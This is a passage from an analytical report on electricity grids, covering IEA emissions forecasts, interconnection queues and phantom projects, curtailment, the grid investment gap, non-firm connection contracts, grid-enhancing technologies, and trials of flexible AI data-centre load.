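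The IEA's next forecast, in the 2025 edition, was more accurate at first. The agency expected emissions to stay flat from 2025 to 2027, and in 2025 they did. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025) then forecast a fall of less than 1% for 2026, but the agency now expects a rise that year.

Both groups of critics can be right, because solar can grow faster than expected without reducing coal use. In 2024 renewable generation grew by a record 865 TWh, but demand grew by 1,150 TWh, partly because of heatwaves, and coal and gas plants supplied much of the rest. The emissions forecast therefore depends as much on demand as on solar.

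The rise in 2026 also makes the forecast for 2030 harder to meet. On February's figures, a 1% rise in 2026 and no change in 2027 would leave emissions at about 14,000 million tonnes. They would then have to fall by about 0.9% a year for three years to reach the IEA's figure for 2030, compared with a fall of 0.2% in 2025.

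## Connection queues and the shortfall in grid investment

The IEA's supply forecast depends on new solar farms, wind farms and batteries being connected to the grid. Data centres and factories need connections too. Renewable power and batteries make up over 90% of the more than 2,500 GW in the world's connection queues, while data centres make up only about 6%.

### How a project joins the grid

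A developer applies to the company that runs the local grid, and the project enters the queue. Engineers then carry out a series of impact studies to see whether the new plant would overload existing equipment. The studies identify which new lines or transformers the grid would need and assign their cost, according to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a yearly dataset on US queues. If the developer accepts the bill, the two sides sign a connection agreement, and construction of the plant and the grid upgrades can go ahead.

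Connecting a project to the grid takes years in the United States. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier, and projects usually took more than five years to start operating, according to laboratory figures published in July 2026 by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Some of that delay has causes other than the grid, because developers also need land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for their power.

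The studies are slow partly because there are so many of them. The US process dates from 2003, when power systems had fewer and larger plants, according to *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025), a slide presentation from the laboratory. A developer could once replace an old coal plant with one big gas plant and one application, but the same capacity in solar farms and batteries may need dozens of applications.

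Withdrawals cause further delay, because each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will be built. Suppose the lines in a district can take another 300 megawatts, and three projects of 200 megawatts each apply in turn. The first fits, but the second does not, so the grid company tells the second developer to pay $40 million for a transformer that makes room for another 400 megawatts. The third project fits in the remaining room and pays nothing. If the second developer then drops out, the transformer is not built and the third project no longer fits. Engineers have to study it again, and its developer may face a $40 million bill that it had not planned for. If that developer leaves too, the next project in line needs a new study.

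Most US grid operators now study projects in groups, or clusters, and split the cost of shared upgrades. This reduces the number of studies, but withdrawals can still raise costs for the remaining projects. If ten projects share an upgrade costing $100 million, each pays $10 million. If four leave and the upgrade is still needed, the other six pay almost $17 million each, and some of them may leave as well. The Southwest Power Pool runs the grid in much of the central United States. In spring 2026, developers withdrew 126 projects totalling 28.5 GW from one of its clusters after seeing their study results, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a review by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi.

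### What the 2,500 GW contains

The IEA gives three components of its total:

| Type of project | Capacity waiting in 2025 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | at least 1,700 GW | 69% |
| Battery storage | more than 600 GW | 24% |
| Data centres | at least 150 GW | 6% |

These add up to 2,450 GW. The rest is probably rounding and other large loads, such as factories and electric vehicle charging stations, for which the agency gives no separate figure.

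The queue is therefore mostly supply and storage projects, although press reports often mention it alongside data centres. Still, the 150 GW of data-centre capacity waiting in the queue is more than the 129 GW the world is projected to add between 2024 and 2030 in the Base case of the IEA's 2025 report on AI.

All three figures cover only projects at "advanced stages", which for the IEA means those late in the connection process or under review. They leave out early applications and projects that are unlikely to happen. Including these would make the total much higher. US queues alone held 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries across all stages at the end of 2025.

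The IEA describes the whole 2,500 GW as "stalled", which is too strong. Even a well-run grid has a queue, because studies and construction take time. If developers proposed 400 GW a year and each project took three years to connect, 1,200 GW would be waiting at any moment even if no project were late. The IEA does not estimate how much of the 2,500 GW has waited longer than it should have.

### Comparison with the 2023 count

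The IEA made its first worldwide survey of grids in 2023, and it has since changed what it counts:

| Year | What the IEA counted | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Renewables at all stages | at least 3,000 GW |
| 2023 | Renewables at advanced stages | 1,500 GW |
| 2024 | Solar and wind at advanced stages | 1,650 GW |
| 2025 | Renewables at advanced stages | at least 1,700 GW |
| 2025 | Renewables, batteries and large loads at advanced stages | more than 2,500 GW |

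The 3,000 GW figure appears in Electrical Review's *Global electricity grid needs $600 billion a year in investment, says IEA*, and the narrower one is in the IEA's *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*. The 2024 figure is from the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025).

The closest comparison is between renewables at advanced stages, which rose from 1,500 to 1,700 GW, or 13%, in about two years. The headline figure rose by two thirds, from 1,500 to 2,500 GW, mostly because the newer figure also includes batteries and large loads. Comparing 2,500 GW with the earlier figure of 3,000 GW would make the queue appear to have shrunk.

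Annual solar and wind construction has grown faster than this queue. In 2023 the agency noted that the 1,500 GW then in the queue was five times the solar and wind capacity added in 2022, which implies additions of about 300 GW. Solar generation alone grew by 620 TWh in 2025, which takes roughly 450 GW of panels. Counting only solar, the 1,700 GW queue was therefore less than four years' worth of additions. Many of those panels are on roofs and never enter a large queue, but the same was true in 2022.

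### Phantom projects

Many applications are speculative or duplicates, and these phantom projects also inflate utilities' demand forecasts. Some developers request more capacity than they need, or keep their place in the queue after a project has stalled, because the place is valuable. The grid company still has to study these requests, which can tie up capacity that a more serious developer could use.

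Estimates for data centres in three countries suggest that only about a fifth of requested capacity is likely to go ahead soon:

| | Capacity requested | Credible part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | not given | not given | about 20% |
| Australia | 44 GW | 8 GW | 18% |
| Brazil | 26 GW | 6 GW | 23% |

The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the three rows measure different things. The US figure is the IEA's estimate, based on utilities' data, of the share of requests that materialise in the short to medium term. The Australian figure is a forecast by the consultancy Oxford Economics of what will enter service. Amazon Web Services, which commissioned the forecast, is a large builder of data centres and would gain if grid companies discounted its rivals' speculative requests. The Brazilian figure comes from the government's Energy Research Office and counts projects that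 were under review or at a late stage in November 2025, some of which may still fail.

The most extreme case may be Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area. Its queue held 293 GW of data-centre requests at the end of September 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). That is almost nine times Oncor's record load of 33.3 GW, and more than the capacity the IEA's Base case projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. When Texas began sorting large customers by how firm their plans were, Oncor put forward 45 GW of load, at least 10 GW of which was already connected. The state's grid operator is due to audit the developers' claims in December.

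Planning is still hard even when planners discount the requests. If a fifth of Oncor's data-centre requests went ahead, they would add about 59 GW, still far more than the utility's record load. A planner who had assumed 10% would underestimate the added load by almost 30 GW.

Batteries attract speculation too, because developers can put them almost anywhere and build them quickly. German network operators received 9,710 requests to connect large batteries in 2024, totalling around 400 GW, and they warn that a significant part are phantom projects. Amprion, one of Germany's four transmission operators, has introduced a €50,000 application fee and says developers are no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue. By the end of 2024, developers in the United States had built only 8% of the battery projects that applied between 2000 and 2019.

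Applying these low rates directly to the 2,500 GW would be wrong, because the IEA has already tried to remove the least likely projects. Multiplying its 150 GW of data centres by 20%, for example, would discount the same speculation twice. But many of the remaining projects will probably never be built. The IEA describes late-stage projects as having a high likelihood of completion, while in the United States more than 40% withdraw even after signing a connection agreement. If 40% of the 2,300 GW of renewables and batteries also dropped out, about 1,400 GW would remain. This is only an illustration, since other countries may have lower withdrawal rates. Still, it suggests that the headline number is best read as an upper limit on what faster connections could deliver. The IEA calls its queue data indicative.

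### The US queue in 2026

The US queue has been shrinking since the end of 2023, when it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies data to the Berkeley laboratory, put it at 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026, down 3.5% in six months. Developers withdrew 245 GW over that period and applied to connect another 224 GW. They withdrew more than 700 GW in all of 2025.

The types of plant in the queue have changed more than the total. Gas-fired capacity rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, while solar fell by 4.7% to 682 GW and offshore wind by 58% to 6.9 GW. The rise in gas fits the IEA's forecast that gas will supply the largest part of the growth in US generation, but doesn't confirm it, because many gas plants in the queue will not be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025. Developers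 had withdrawn 75%, and the remaining 12% was still undecided.

Procedural changes explain much of the recent decline. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most US transmission, adopted Order 2023. The order requires cluster studies, deposits and proof that developers control their land, and it penalises some withdrawals. Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw (2026) report in *Energy Law* that a federal appeals court upheld it in July 2026. Politics also contributed. Withdrawals peaked in the second half of 2025, which Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links to the tax law that ended credits for wind and solar and to decision deadlines for two very large clusters.

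Wilson (2026) concludes in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* that connection queues are "not a construction forecast". Wilson reports, for example, that the PJM grid's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had closed the queue to new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog. When it opened the first round of its new process, 715 projects totalling more than 200 GW qualified for study. In Texas, where FERC's order does not apply, the queue grew from 245 to 421 GW over the same three years.

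Some evidence suggests that waiting times are falling. Projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Projects that withdrew had waited 21 months, down from 35. Interconnection.fyi credits Order 2023 for the quicker withdrawals. This is plausible, because early deadlines and deposits push weak projects out. The order is less likely to explain the faster completions, because a project that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in 2021 and so went through most of the old process.

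Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy business group, was more cautious. In June it found significant progress on reform but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). The review behind that finding, Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, reports that most regions were still putting the changes into practice. In November FERC approved new rules to speed up older studies at MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest. MISO had said that without them, groups of projects totalling about 125 GW would face delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

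### Why grids take longer to build than their users

New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and build, according to the IEA. A solar or wind farm takes 1 to 5 years, a data centre 1 to 3 and vehicle charging stations 1 to 2. If planning for a data centre and a new transmission line to supply it both began in 2027, the data centre could open in 2029, but a line that takes eight years would not be ready until 2035.

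The IEA found in its 2025 transmission study that permitting is the main cause of project delays, especially in rich countries. A long line crosses many properties and local jurisdictions, and opposition in one of them can hold up the whole route. Long waits for equipment have become a second cause. In the agency's industry survey, buyers waited two to three years for cables and up to four years for large power transformers, almost twice as long as in 2021. They waited more than five years for direct-current cables, which carry power over long distances or under the sea.

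Equipment prices have risen along with waiting times. Cables cost nearly twice as much in 2024 as in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, and power transformers about 75% more. In February 2026 the IEA said the prices of key grid components had nearly doubled in five years. Manufacturers are expanding their factories but are unsure how long the demand will last. Grid companies also need more workers. About 8 million people build, maintain and operate grids worldwide, and the agency estimates that current policies will require another 1.5 million by 2030.

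### Curtailment

Congestion also affects plants that are already connected. When a line is full, the grid operator may order a wind or solar farm behind it to produce less, a practice called curtailment, and ask a plant on the other side of the bottleneck to produce more. That plant often burns gas or coal, so congestion can raise costs and emissions.

| Share of potential output curtailed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
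|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, wind and solar | – | – | 15% |
| United Kingdom, onshore wind | 6% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Germany, wind | above 5% | above 5% | above 5% |
| Germany, solar | – | – | 2% |
| China, wind | – | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| China, solar | – | 2% | 3.2% |

These figures cover only curtailment for technical reasons. They leave out producers that switch off because the market price is too low.

Chile's curtailment rate was its highest since 2017. China's rate is much lower but matters more for the world total. It rose above 5% for both wind and solar in 2025, according to preliminary data. Since these sources provided 22% of China's electricity, the country lost more than 100 TWh of potential output, which exceeds the 70 TWh increase in data centres' consumption worldwide that year. China builds transmission lines quickly, but curtailment is rising because it adds solar and wind farms even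 faster.

Some curtailment makes economic sense. A line big enough to carry a region's full wind output on the windiest day of the year would be partly unused on most other days, and could cost more than the extra electricity is worth. Accepting a few per cent of curtailment also allows more projects to connect to existing lines. Rising curtailment rates still show that congestion is getting worse.

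### The investment gap

The world spends about $400 billion a year on grids, according to the February report, and the IEA says this must rise by about 50% by 2030 to meet the demand it forecasts. That implies about $600 billion a year. In 2023 the agency called for spending to double by 2030, from around $300 billion to more than $600 billion.

The target has therefore hardly changed, while spending has risen by about a third. However, the 2023 target was for a grid that would let countries meet their climate goals, whereas the 2026 target is for one that can serve the expected demand. After recent price rises, $600 billion also buys fewer lines and transformers.

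Newer data make the gap look smaller still. In May 2026 the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* projected that grid spending would approach $550 billion in 2026, nearly 20% more than in 2025. This implies about $460 billion for 2025, well above the $400 billion that *Electricity 2026* gave in February as current spending. The February figure probably refers to an earlier year or a different measure. From $550 billion, spending would need to grow by only another 9% to reach $600 billion.

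That comparison is too optimistic, because part of the increase pays for more expensive equipment. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) warns of this but does not give the share. If components account for half of a project's cost and their prices rise by 14% a year, which would roughly double them in five years, total costs rise by 7%. A 20% increase in spending then pays for about 12% more construction. Money spent in 2026 also does little for projects that are waiting now, because the lines it funds may take years to enter service.

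The balance between grids and power plants has nevertheless improved, and the IEA calls the shift towards grids and storage a "welcome rebalancing". The agency expects about $665 billion to go to renewable power projects in 2026, or 70% of all spending on generation. Total spending on generation is thus around $950 billion, and the world spends about 58 cents on grids for every dollar it spends on power plants.

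Grid investment is also unevenly distributed. Rich countries and China account for about 80% of investment in transmission, the high-voltage part of the grid. In 2023 the IEA reported that grid investment in other developing countries had been falling, even though their demand was growing fast. India and Southeast Asia make up almost a fifth of the demand growth in the February forecast, so a worldwide total of $600 billion could still leave them with too little investment.

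### Whether the grid is the main constraint

The IEA describes a lack of grid capacity as "a critical bottleneck in many regions". The news site Electrek went further, writing that generation "isn't the main bottleneck anymore" and that the grid is. Gillett (2026) similarly argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to where they need it.

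Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Europe. Many EU countries are short of connection capacity, according to CEER, the association of European energy regulators, and Germany is curtailing wind farms while other projects wait to connect. More power plants in the wrong places would only waste more electricity. New lines also usually take longer to build than the plants or data centres that need them.

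The case for generation is stronger in parts of the United States. PJM's 2025 *Interconnection Reform Progress Fact Sheet* attributes a growing imbalance between supply and demand to rising load and power plant closures. The shortage matters most at peak load, when a new line helps only if a neighbouring region has spare power at the same time.

But slow connections can themselves cause a shortage of power plants. PJM closed its queue to new requests for years while demand was rising, so developers may have been unable to get some of the plants it now lacks approved in time. More than 50 GW of solar, wind and battery projects now have permission to connect to PJM's grid, but Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* asks whether anyone will build them. If projects with permission still do not go ahead, the obstacle is more likely to be finance, local permits, equipment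 or a lack of buyers than the connection queue.

*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that data centres also face local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment, which threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. Operators that build their own gas plants to avoid the connection queue must compete for scarce turbines. In February 2026 the IEA said that grid congestion puts a fifth of the world's data-centre construction at risk of delay. In 2025 it had given a similar share but named equipment shortages as a cause alongside slow connections.

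The main constraint varies by region and type of project. The grid is probably the main obstacle for a wind farm in northern Germany, and for a data centre that could open in two years but would have to wait eight years for a power line. In PJM, the lack of generation at peak times is at least as serious as the limits of the grid. Slow transformer deliveries matter in both cases, because power plants, data centres and substations all need transformers. A utility with an approved route for a line and enough money to build it may still wait four years for delivery.

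## Ways to connect projects before new lines are built

The IEA estimates that existing grids could connect another 1,200–1,600 GW of queued projects before new lines are built. That is roughly half to two thirds of the capacity in the world's connection queues. Non-firm connections would make room for 750–900 GW. Grid companies grant these sooner, on condition that they can restrict the user when the grid is congested. Better equipment and software on existing lines would make room for the other 450–700 GW.

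### How the IEA made its estimate

The IEA started with public statements about non-firm connections from grid operators, regulators and governments in countries that already use them, and with research papers and case studies on technology. It then extended both sets of findings to the whole world using data on each region's grid, such as line length at each voltage, wire type, congestion, and average and peak demand.

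The agency calls the result a high-level estimate. It did not check whether particular substations have room, whether voltages would stay within safe limits, or when each project would produce or consume power. A line may have room for a 200-megawatt solar farm even if the transformer at its end does not, and finding that out would require a connection study.

The gains from different technologies also overlap. Suppose sensors would make room for another 250 megawatts on a full line, and a device that steers power onto a neighbouring line would make room for 200. With both, a nearby transformer might reach its limit after 300 megawatts, so together they add 300 rather than 450. The IEA's separate estimates for seven technologies add up to about 1,190–1,645 GW, but its estimate for using them together is only around 40% of that.

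The IEA's ranges for technology and non-firm connections add up exactly to the total, so it does not seem to have made the same correction for overlap between these two. Some overlap is likely, because sensors that let a line carry more power on cool days may reduce the cuts to non-firm projects already on it without making room for new ones.

### Types of non-firm connection

Under a traditional firm connection, a user may draw or feed in power up to a fixed limit at any time. Non-firm contracts relax that promise in several ways:

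| Type | What the user accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-limited | A permanent cap below the size of its equipment | A 100 MW solar farm never feeds in more than 70 MW |
| Time-limited | A lower limit at scheduled times | A factory draws less on winter evenings |
| Dynamic envelope | A limit that changes with grid conditions, announced ahead | A battery receives tomorrow's limits today |
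| Fully flexible | Cuts at any time, without a forecast | A data centre must reduce its load after a line fails |

A permanent cap costs a solar farm little, because the farm rarely reaches full output and power is often cheap when it does. A fully flexible contract makes the best use of the grid but is the hardest to finance, because nobody can predict how many hours of income the project will lose.

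### Whom the operator cuts first

Suppose three wind farms of 100 megawatts each share a line that can carry 240. At full output, they must cut 60 megawatts between them. Under "last in, first out", which National Grid uses in the UK, the newest farm loses all 60. National Grid's company in New York divides cuts by size, so each farm would lose 20. Electricity North West, a regional British operator, gives users a quota of hours and bases cuts on how much of it each has left. An operator can also use bids, cutting the generator with the most expensive power first.

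A last-in, first-out rule protects early investors because later projects cannot increase their losses. But the newest project bears the whole risk, even if it produces the cheapest power.

When a grid company restricts a user with a firm connection, it generally pays compensation and spreads the cost over all customers. Users with non-firm connections are usually restricted first and without compensation. Non-firm contracts therefore shift part of the cost of congestion from electricity bills to the projects, which in return start earlier and often pay lower fees. Restrictions of the same length can cost a project more when they coincide with high prices.

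### The Dutch 85% contract

In the Netherlands, the transmission operator TenneT offers a contract that guarantees users full capacity for at least 85% of the year. TenneT can restrict them for the remaining 15%, or up to 1,314 hours, with one day's notice, according to the market analysts Modo Energy.

Modo Energy puts the normal charge for drawing power from the high-voltage grid at €116,000–150,000 per megawatt a year, and the discount under the contract at up to 62%. With the full discount, a 200-megawatt battery would pay about €9–11 million a year instead of €23–30 million. If TenneT used all 1,314 restricted hours, the saving would be €55–71 per megawatt for each of those hours, and more if it used fewer.

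A battery may be viable only with the discount. Modo Energy calculates that the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive two hours of the day was worth an average of €91,000 per megawatt a year between January 2025 and July 2026. That would cover the discounted grid charge of €44,000–57,000 but not the full charge, though batteries also have other sources of income. An analyst at Aurora Energy Research, quoted in ESS News' *Battery developers race for Dutch grid access* (2025), also found that the discount outweighs the restrictions.

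The contract suits data centres much less well because, in the worst case, one would have to run on its own power for the equivalent of almost 55 days a year. Hennig, Kunz and Schramm, three TenneT researchers, describe another Dutch contract that is completely non-firm and would suit data centres even less.

TenneT found 9.1 GW of room on its high-voltage grid outside peak hours, pv magazine reports. By April 2025 customers had applied for more than 70 GW, though some battery developers had applied several times, according to Power Technology. In October 2025, TenneT was preparing to give batteries about two thirds of the available capacity, or 6 GW (ESS News' *6 GW of Dutch batteries about to get grid access* (2025)). That is close to the 5–7 GW of batteries that could be profitable in the Netherlands by 2030, according to a Dutch supply study cited by Energymagz, so most of the 70 GW was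 never likely to be built.

TenneT warns that batteries following only market prices can add to congestion, for example by discharging at full power into lines that wind farms have already filled. In April 2026 it signed a contract for a 200-megawatt battery in North Brabant that can run for four hours. The owner agreed not to discharge when renewable output is high and to discharge when demand is high, Energy-Storage.news' *TenneT signs contract with developer for ‘first controllable congestion mitigator’ BESS project* reports. Projects that relieve congestion this way can now move ahead in the Dutch connection queue, according to ESS News' *TenneT and GES ink landmark deal for 800 MWh “congestion mitigator” battery*. The Dutch regulator, ACM, has also obtained binding commitments from TenneT and six regional operators to let more companies use flexible contracts in 2026.

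### Results in France, Japan and elsewhere

France has used permanent caps for wind and solar farms since 2021. Its transmission operator, RTE, estimates that the caps freed 18 GW in four years. Japan applies non-firm terms to all new generators, even where the grid has room, and had received requests for 26 GW by October 2024. Compulsory schemes have met opposition in other countries.

The Dutch figure is capacity on offer, the French one is an operator's estimate and the Japanese one counts applications. Even if all of this capacity became working projects, it would total 53 GW, about 7% of the low end of the IEA's worldwide estimate for non-firm connections. The rest depends on other countries adopting similar contracts and getting similar results. By November 2025, 15 EU members had adopted such contracts, under a directive that requires regulators to provide for them where the grid is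 short of capacity.

### How to get more from existing lines

The IEA gives the following figures for grid-enhancing technologies and for larger upgrades:

| Technology | Extra capacity where used | Time to install | World potential if used alone (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 1–2 years | 165–230 |
| Dynamic transformer rating | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 75–115 |
| Topology optimisation | 5–15% | 1–2 years | 75–120 |
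| Power flow control | 10–20% | 2–3 years | 165–260 |
| Batteries as grid equipment | 30–40% | 2–3 years | 95–140 |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 3–4 years | 255–320 |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 4–7 years | 360–460 |

**Dynamic line rating** adjusts the limit on a power line's current to suit the weather. Current heats the wire, making it expand and sag towards the ground, so operators usually set a fixed limit that is safe on a hot day with little wind. With dynamic rating, they can raise the limit when sensors and weather forecasts show that the air is cooling the wire more than it would on such a day. Lines can then typically carry 20–30% more for around 90% of the year. The remaining 10% will often include hot, still afternoons, when air conditioning pushes up peak load. This makes the technology more useful to wind farms, which produce most when the wind is also cooling the lines,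 than to a data centre that needs power around the clock. Dynamic transformer rating does the same for transformers.

**Power flow control** shifts electricity from full lines to neighbouring lines with spare capacity. Electricity divides between parallel lines according to their reactance, a form of resistance to alternating current, regardless of how much each can safely carry. If two parallel lines are each rated at 1,000 megawatts and the first has half the reactance of the second, the first carries twice as much power. When it is full, the second carries only 500 megawatts, so the pair can deliver 1,500. A device that raises the first line's reactance to match the second's would let them deliver 2,000. Real networks are more complicated and the gains are smaller, but such devices freed more than 2 GW of capacity in northern England and 1.2 GW in Colombia.

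**Topology optimisation** also redirects power, but with switches the grid already has. Software calculates which substation circuit breakers to open or close so that power flows around a congested line. In case studies, mainly from the United States, this raised the flow through congested areas by more than 10%.

**Batteries as grid equipment** allow operators to use capacity that they normally keep in reserve. If one of two parallel lines fails, its power instantly moves to the other, so operators may load each line to only about 70% of its capacity. A battery beyond the bottleneck can supply customers after a failure while operators reduce the flow, so the lines can normally run closer to their limit. In Australia, the 300-megawatt Victorian Big Battery frees 250 megawatts of capacity on the link between Victoria and New South Wales in summer.

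**Reconductoring** means replacing the wires on existing towers. Advanced wires sag less when hot and can carry up to twice the power. TenneT is raising the limit on part of its network from 2,500 to 4,000 amperes, a gain of 60%. Using the same towers usually avoids a full permitting procedure.

**Voltage uprating** raises a line's capacity because power is proportional to voltage times current. A line that goes from 275 to 400 kilovolts, as National Grid plans in central England, carries 45% more power at the same current. On long lines, where voltage drop limits capacity before heat does, capacity rises with the square of the voltage, so the same change more than doubles it. Crews may have to replace towers, insulators and transformers, so the work can take up to seven years, as long as building some new lines.

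Only the last two provide capacity that the IEA rates as highly dependable. The quicker options depend more on the weather or on active management, so a grid company can rarely rely on them alone to promise a customer a firm connection.

### Why operators hesitate

According to the IEA, the obstacles to dynamic line rating are mostly institutional, since the technology has proved safe. Engineers get little credit for safely running a line closer to its limit, but would take much of the blame for an outage. Control rooms also need better forecasts and staff who understand both the old equipment and the new software.

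Regulation can make this worse. Many utilities earn a set return on the money they invest. At 8%, a $500 million line earns $40 million a year, while $5 million of sensors earns $400,000, even if the sensors solve the same problem. Regulators can correct this by letting utilities keep part of what they save, and rising bills have strengthened the case for doing so. *GETs, demand response can ease near-term data center electricity price pressure* (Howland, 2026) describes a report that recommends grid-enhancing technologies and cuts in demand to relieve pressure on prices.

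### Deposits, readiness tests and auctions

Other reforms change who gets the available capacity without adding any. Many grid companies are replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". In the US, for example, Order 2023 requires developers to show rights to at least 90% of the land for their project when they apply. The UK has set readiness tests for its entire queue and expects these and related reforms to release about 100 GW. That capacity comes from removing weaker projects, so it should not be added to the IEA's estimate.

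Deposits deter speculative requests only if they are large enough. ComEd, Chicago's utility, asks for a refundable deposit of $1 million from data centres that request 50 megawatts or more. A data centre of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so the deposit may deter small speculators but not a large company holding places in several queues.

Auctions and tenders test more directly how much a developer wants a connection. Romania auctions ten-year connection rights to power plants and batteries, and the Australian state of New South Wales holds tenders for a renewable energy zone. Spain's tender for 3.7 GW of large loads instead favours the projects that would cut carbon emissions most. Grid companies can also speed up their own work. The Midwestern operator MISO expects automation to make part of its studies eight times faster.

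### Fast tracks for large loads

In the United States, the Southwest Power Pool approved a 90-day study process in September 2025 for large loads that accept cuts to their power supply or come with their own generation. The ICF consultants Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that data centres in markets short of power increasingly have to do one or the other.

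Under Ireland's stricter rules from December 2025, every new data centre that connects must provide generation or storage equal to its maximum draw, so a 100-megawatt site needs 100 megawatts of its own. This capacity can support the grid at peak times, though owners have to pay for equipment that may stand idle most of the year. Each new data centre must also get at least 80% of its yearly electricity from Irish renewables.

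The UK's AI Growth Zones give priority to sites of 100–500 MW that the government considers strategically important. Their developers may build their own lines and substations. According to the IEA, the scheme also selects sites for viability and does not require them to accept cuts to their power supply. The British queue of large loads waiting for grid connections tripled from 41 to 125 GW in the seven months to June 2025, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius.

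### How much load the US grid could take if data centres were flexible

The best-known estimate comes from a Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). It found that the United States could add 76 GW of constant new load if operators could cut that load's annual consumption by 0.25%. The figure rises to 98 GW with a 0.5% cut and 126 GW with a 1% cut.

"Rethinking Load Growth", a 2025 Duke University study, used nine years of hourly demand data from 22 grids that serve 95% of US peak load. It added the same amount of new load to every hour and counted any excess over the highest past peak for that season as a cut. It then calculated how much load could be added before the cuts averaged 0.25% of the electricity the new load could use in a year.

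That share equals about 22 hours a year at full load, but most cuts are partial, so they are spread over an average of 85 hours. The new load falls by about a quarter in a typical hour of cuts, and has to fall by more than half in about 12 of the 85 hours. A typical event lasts 1.7 hours.

A constant load of 76 GW would use 666 TWh a year, about three times the growth the IEA expects in US data centres' annual demand by 2030. A third of this headroom would be enough to meet that growth nationally, but data centres cluster in a few places. The PJM grid, which includes Northern Virginia, has 13 GW of the 76 GW.

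Norris and colleagues warn against treating the result as an accurate estimate of how much new demand the system can take. They did not model transmission lines or the time power plants need to start. Their figures are nine-year averages, so data centres would face more cuts in the worst years. But they also ignored the spare capacity that grids keep above past peaks, which makes the estimate too low.

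Another difficulty is that the calculation assumes the grid can meet demand as high as the summer peak in April or October, when utilities shut many plants for maintenance. In October 2026 PJM issued an alert when warm weather arrived during these shutdowns, and it says data centres are shortening the autumn period available for maintenance (EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026)).

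Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers*, did model the local lines, for six possible sites in PJM. They found that a 500-megawatt data centre could open three to five years sooner if it used its own resources for 40–70 hours a year, and that it could get grid power in more than 99% of hours. The earlier opening follows largely from their assumptions that construction takes two years and major grid upgrades take five to seven. Google, which would benefit from faster connections, funded the study. Cuts in grid power caused by full lines lasted 4 to 16 hours at a time, much longer than those in the Duke study, so a typical battery alone could not cover the longest ones.

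### Trials that slowed down computing

A data centre can draw less power from the grid by using batteries or generators, or by doing less computing. Training an AI model suits the last option because the software regularly saves its progress. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that operators can pause a job and resume it from the last saved state. Chatbots are harder to pause because their users expect an immediate answer.

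In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI tested this on 256 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Its software lowered the chips' power limits, paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) report in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours on two days of high demand. They sorted jobs by how much slowdown customers would accept, from none to 50%, and every job stayed within its limit. They had measured each job's behaviour beforehand and left real-time services alone.

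A trial in London in December 2025 was harder because the grid company sent some orders without warning. The cluster of 96 newer chips cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds, and in a separate test by 40% in about a minute. It held smaller and larger cuts for up to 10 hours, while the most important jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* mentions more than 200 simulated grid events, but the joint report lists 22 events with over 200 power targets in total.

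The Phoenix cut was about as deep as the typical hourly cut in the Duke study, and it lasted longer. The worst hours would need cuts of more than half, which neither trial reached. Both trials were tiny. The London cluster drew 130 kilowatts, so a 1 GW data centre would be nearly 8,000 times as large. Emerald AI, which sells the software, helped write both reports.

### Objections from the grid side

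PJM's independent market monitor, a company that checks whether its markets are fair, doubts that data centres would cut their power use when the grid needs them to. In PJM, flexibility means voluntary cuts in emergencies, according to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*. PJM can ask customers to use less, but it cannot switch them off or send precise orders to a single site. The Texas operator, by contrast, can give enforceable orders to particular loads and penalise any that do not comply.

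PJM's market monitor modelled 20 GW of new data centres. If all of them accepted power cuts, other customers would pay an extra $396 million a year. If a tenth refused, the extra cost would reach $5.48 billion, because PJM would run short of capacity and its auction price would jump to the maximum. The second figure depends on that assumed price jump, but it shows why PJM would need binding contracts. The monitor supports only data centres that bring enough new generation to match their demand.

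PJM has since proposed to connect large loads on condition that they cut consumption when the system is under strain. RTO Insider reports that federal regulators rejected the monitor's complaint, which sought to let PJM refuse such customers.

### Data-centre flexibility in 2026

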